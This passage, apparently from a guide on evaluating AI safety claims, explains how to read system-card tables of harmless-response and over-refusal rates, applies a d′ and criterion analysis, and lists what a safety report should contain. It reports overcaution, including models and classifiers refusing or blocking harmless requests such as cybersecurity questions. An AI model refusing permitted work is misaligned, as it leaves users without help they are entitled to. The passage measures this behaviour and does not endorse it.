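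### Reading a system card

Anthropic's system cards report the harmless response rate and the over-refusal rate in separate tables and don't combine them. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the *harmless response rate* (the share of harmful prompts to which the response did not facilitate the harm) and the over-refusal rate on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Both sets of prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its API without a system prompt, and with the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai.

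| Model | Harmless responses, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 0 | 99.53 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 98.54 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 ± 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 99.20 ± 0.07 | 1.54 ± 0.10 |

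On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refuses fewer harmless prompts than Fable 5 and is equally safe within the margin of error, so a reader can call it better on this test. On the API, its safety rate is 2.3 points lower. Over-refusal there was already close to zero, so the harmless prompts can't show whether the model became more helpful as it became less safe. It may have, or it may just have become worse at recognizing harm.

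The card's text partly supports the second reading. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from prompts about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it grades such responses strictly and that many of them discouraged drug use. A grader who put more value on reducing harm to drug users would have found a smaller gap.

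The two configurations also give two operating points for each model. The system prompt raised Opus 5's safety rate by 2.2 points and its over-refusal rate by 0.4 points. If we treat every harmless response as a refusal, *d′* fell only from 4.91 to 4.78, while the criterion fell from 0.67 to 0.21. For Sonnet 5, *d′* rose from 4.35 to 4.57 and the criterion fell from 0.34 to −0.12. These estimates are rough because the rates are so high, but they fit Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how cautious a model is.

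Neither configuration includes all the safeguards that users encounter. Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that, according to Anthropic, still block some harmless requests, especially about cybersecurity. The over-refusal rates in the table exclude these blocks, so some users will see more refusals than the table shows.

Comparing scores between cards is riskier than comparing them within one. Anthropic warns that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updates its tests. Claude Opus 4.1's harmless response rate of 98.76 per cent in an older Anthropic card doesn't show that it is safer than Fable 5.1, because the prompts and the grading may have changed.

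Two results in other system cards could be shifts along a trade-off curve. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work, and refused malicious requests least often, among the models compared on agent tasks. Anthropic reports the opposite pattern for Sonnet 5 on similar tests, where it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports high harmless response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, a combination that is harder to explain by caution alone.

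### What a report should contain

- The decision or claim that the score is meant to support, with estimates of *p* and *k* if it concerns deployment
- Both rates at every setting tested, with the number of prompts and the margins of error
- The formula of any combined score and its exchange rate at the reported operating points
- The range of exchange rates over which the ranking holds
- For a claim of progress, a trade-off curve, the answer rates at a matched safety rate, or a discriminability index with its assumed slope
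- The source of the prompts, the grading method, and the treatment of partial answers and clarifying questions
- The system prompt, classifiers and other safeguards in place during the test
- Whether anyone used the score or the test prompts to train or select the model
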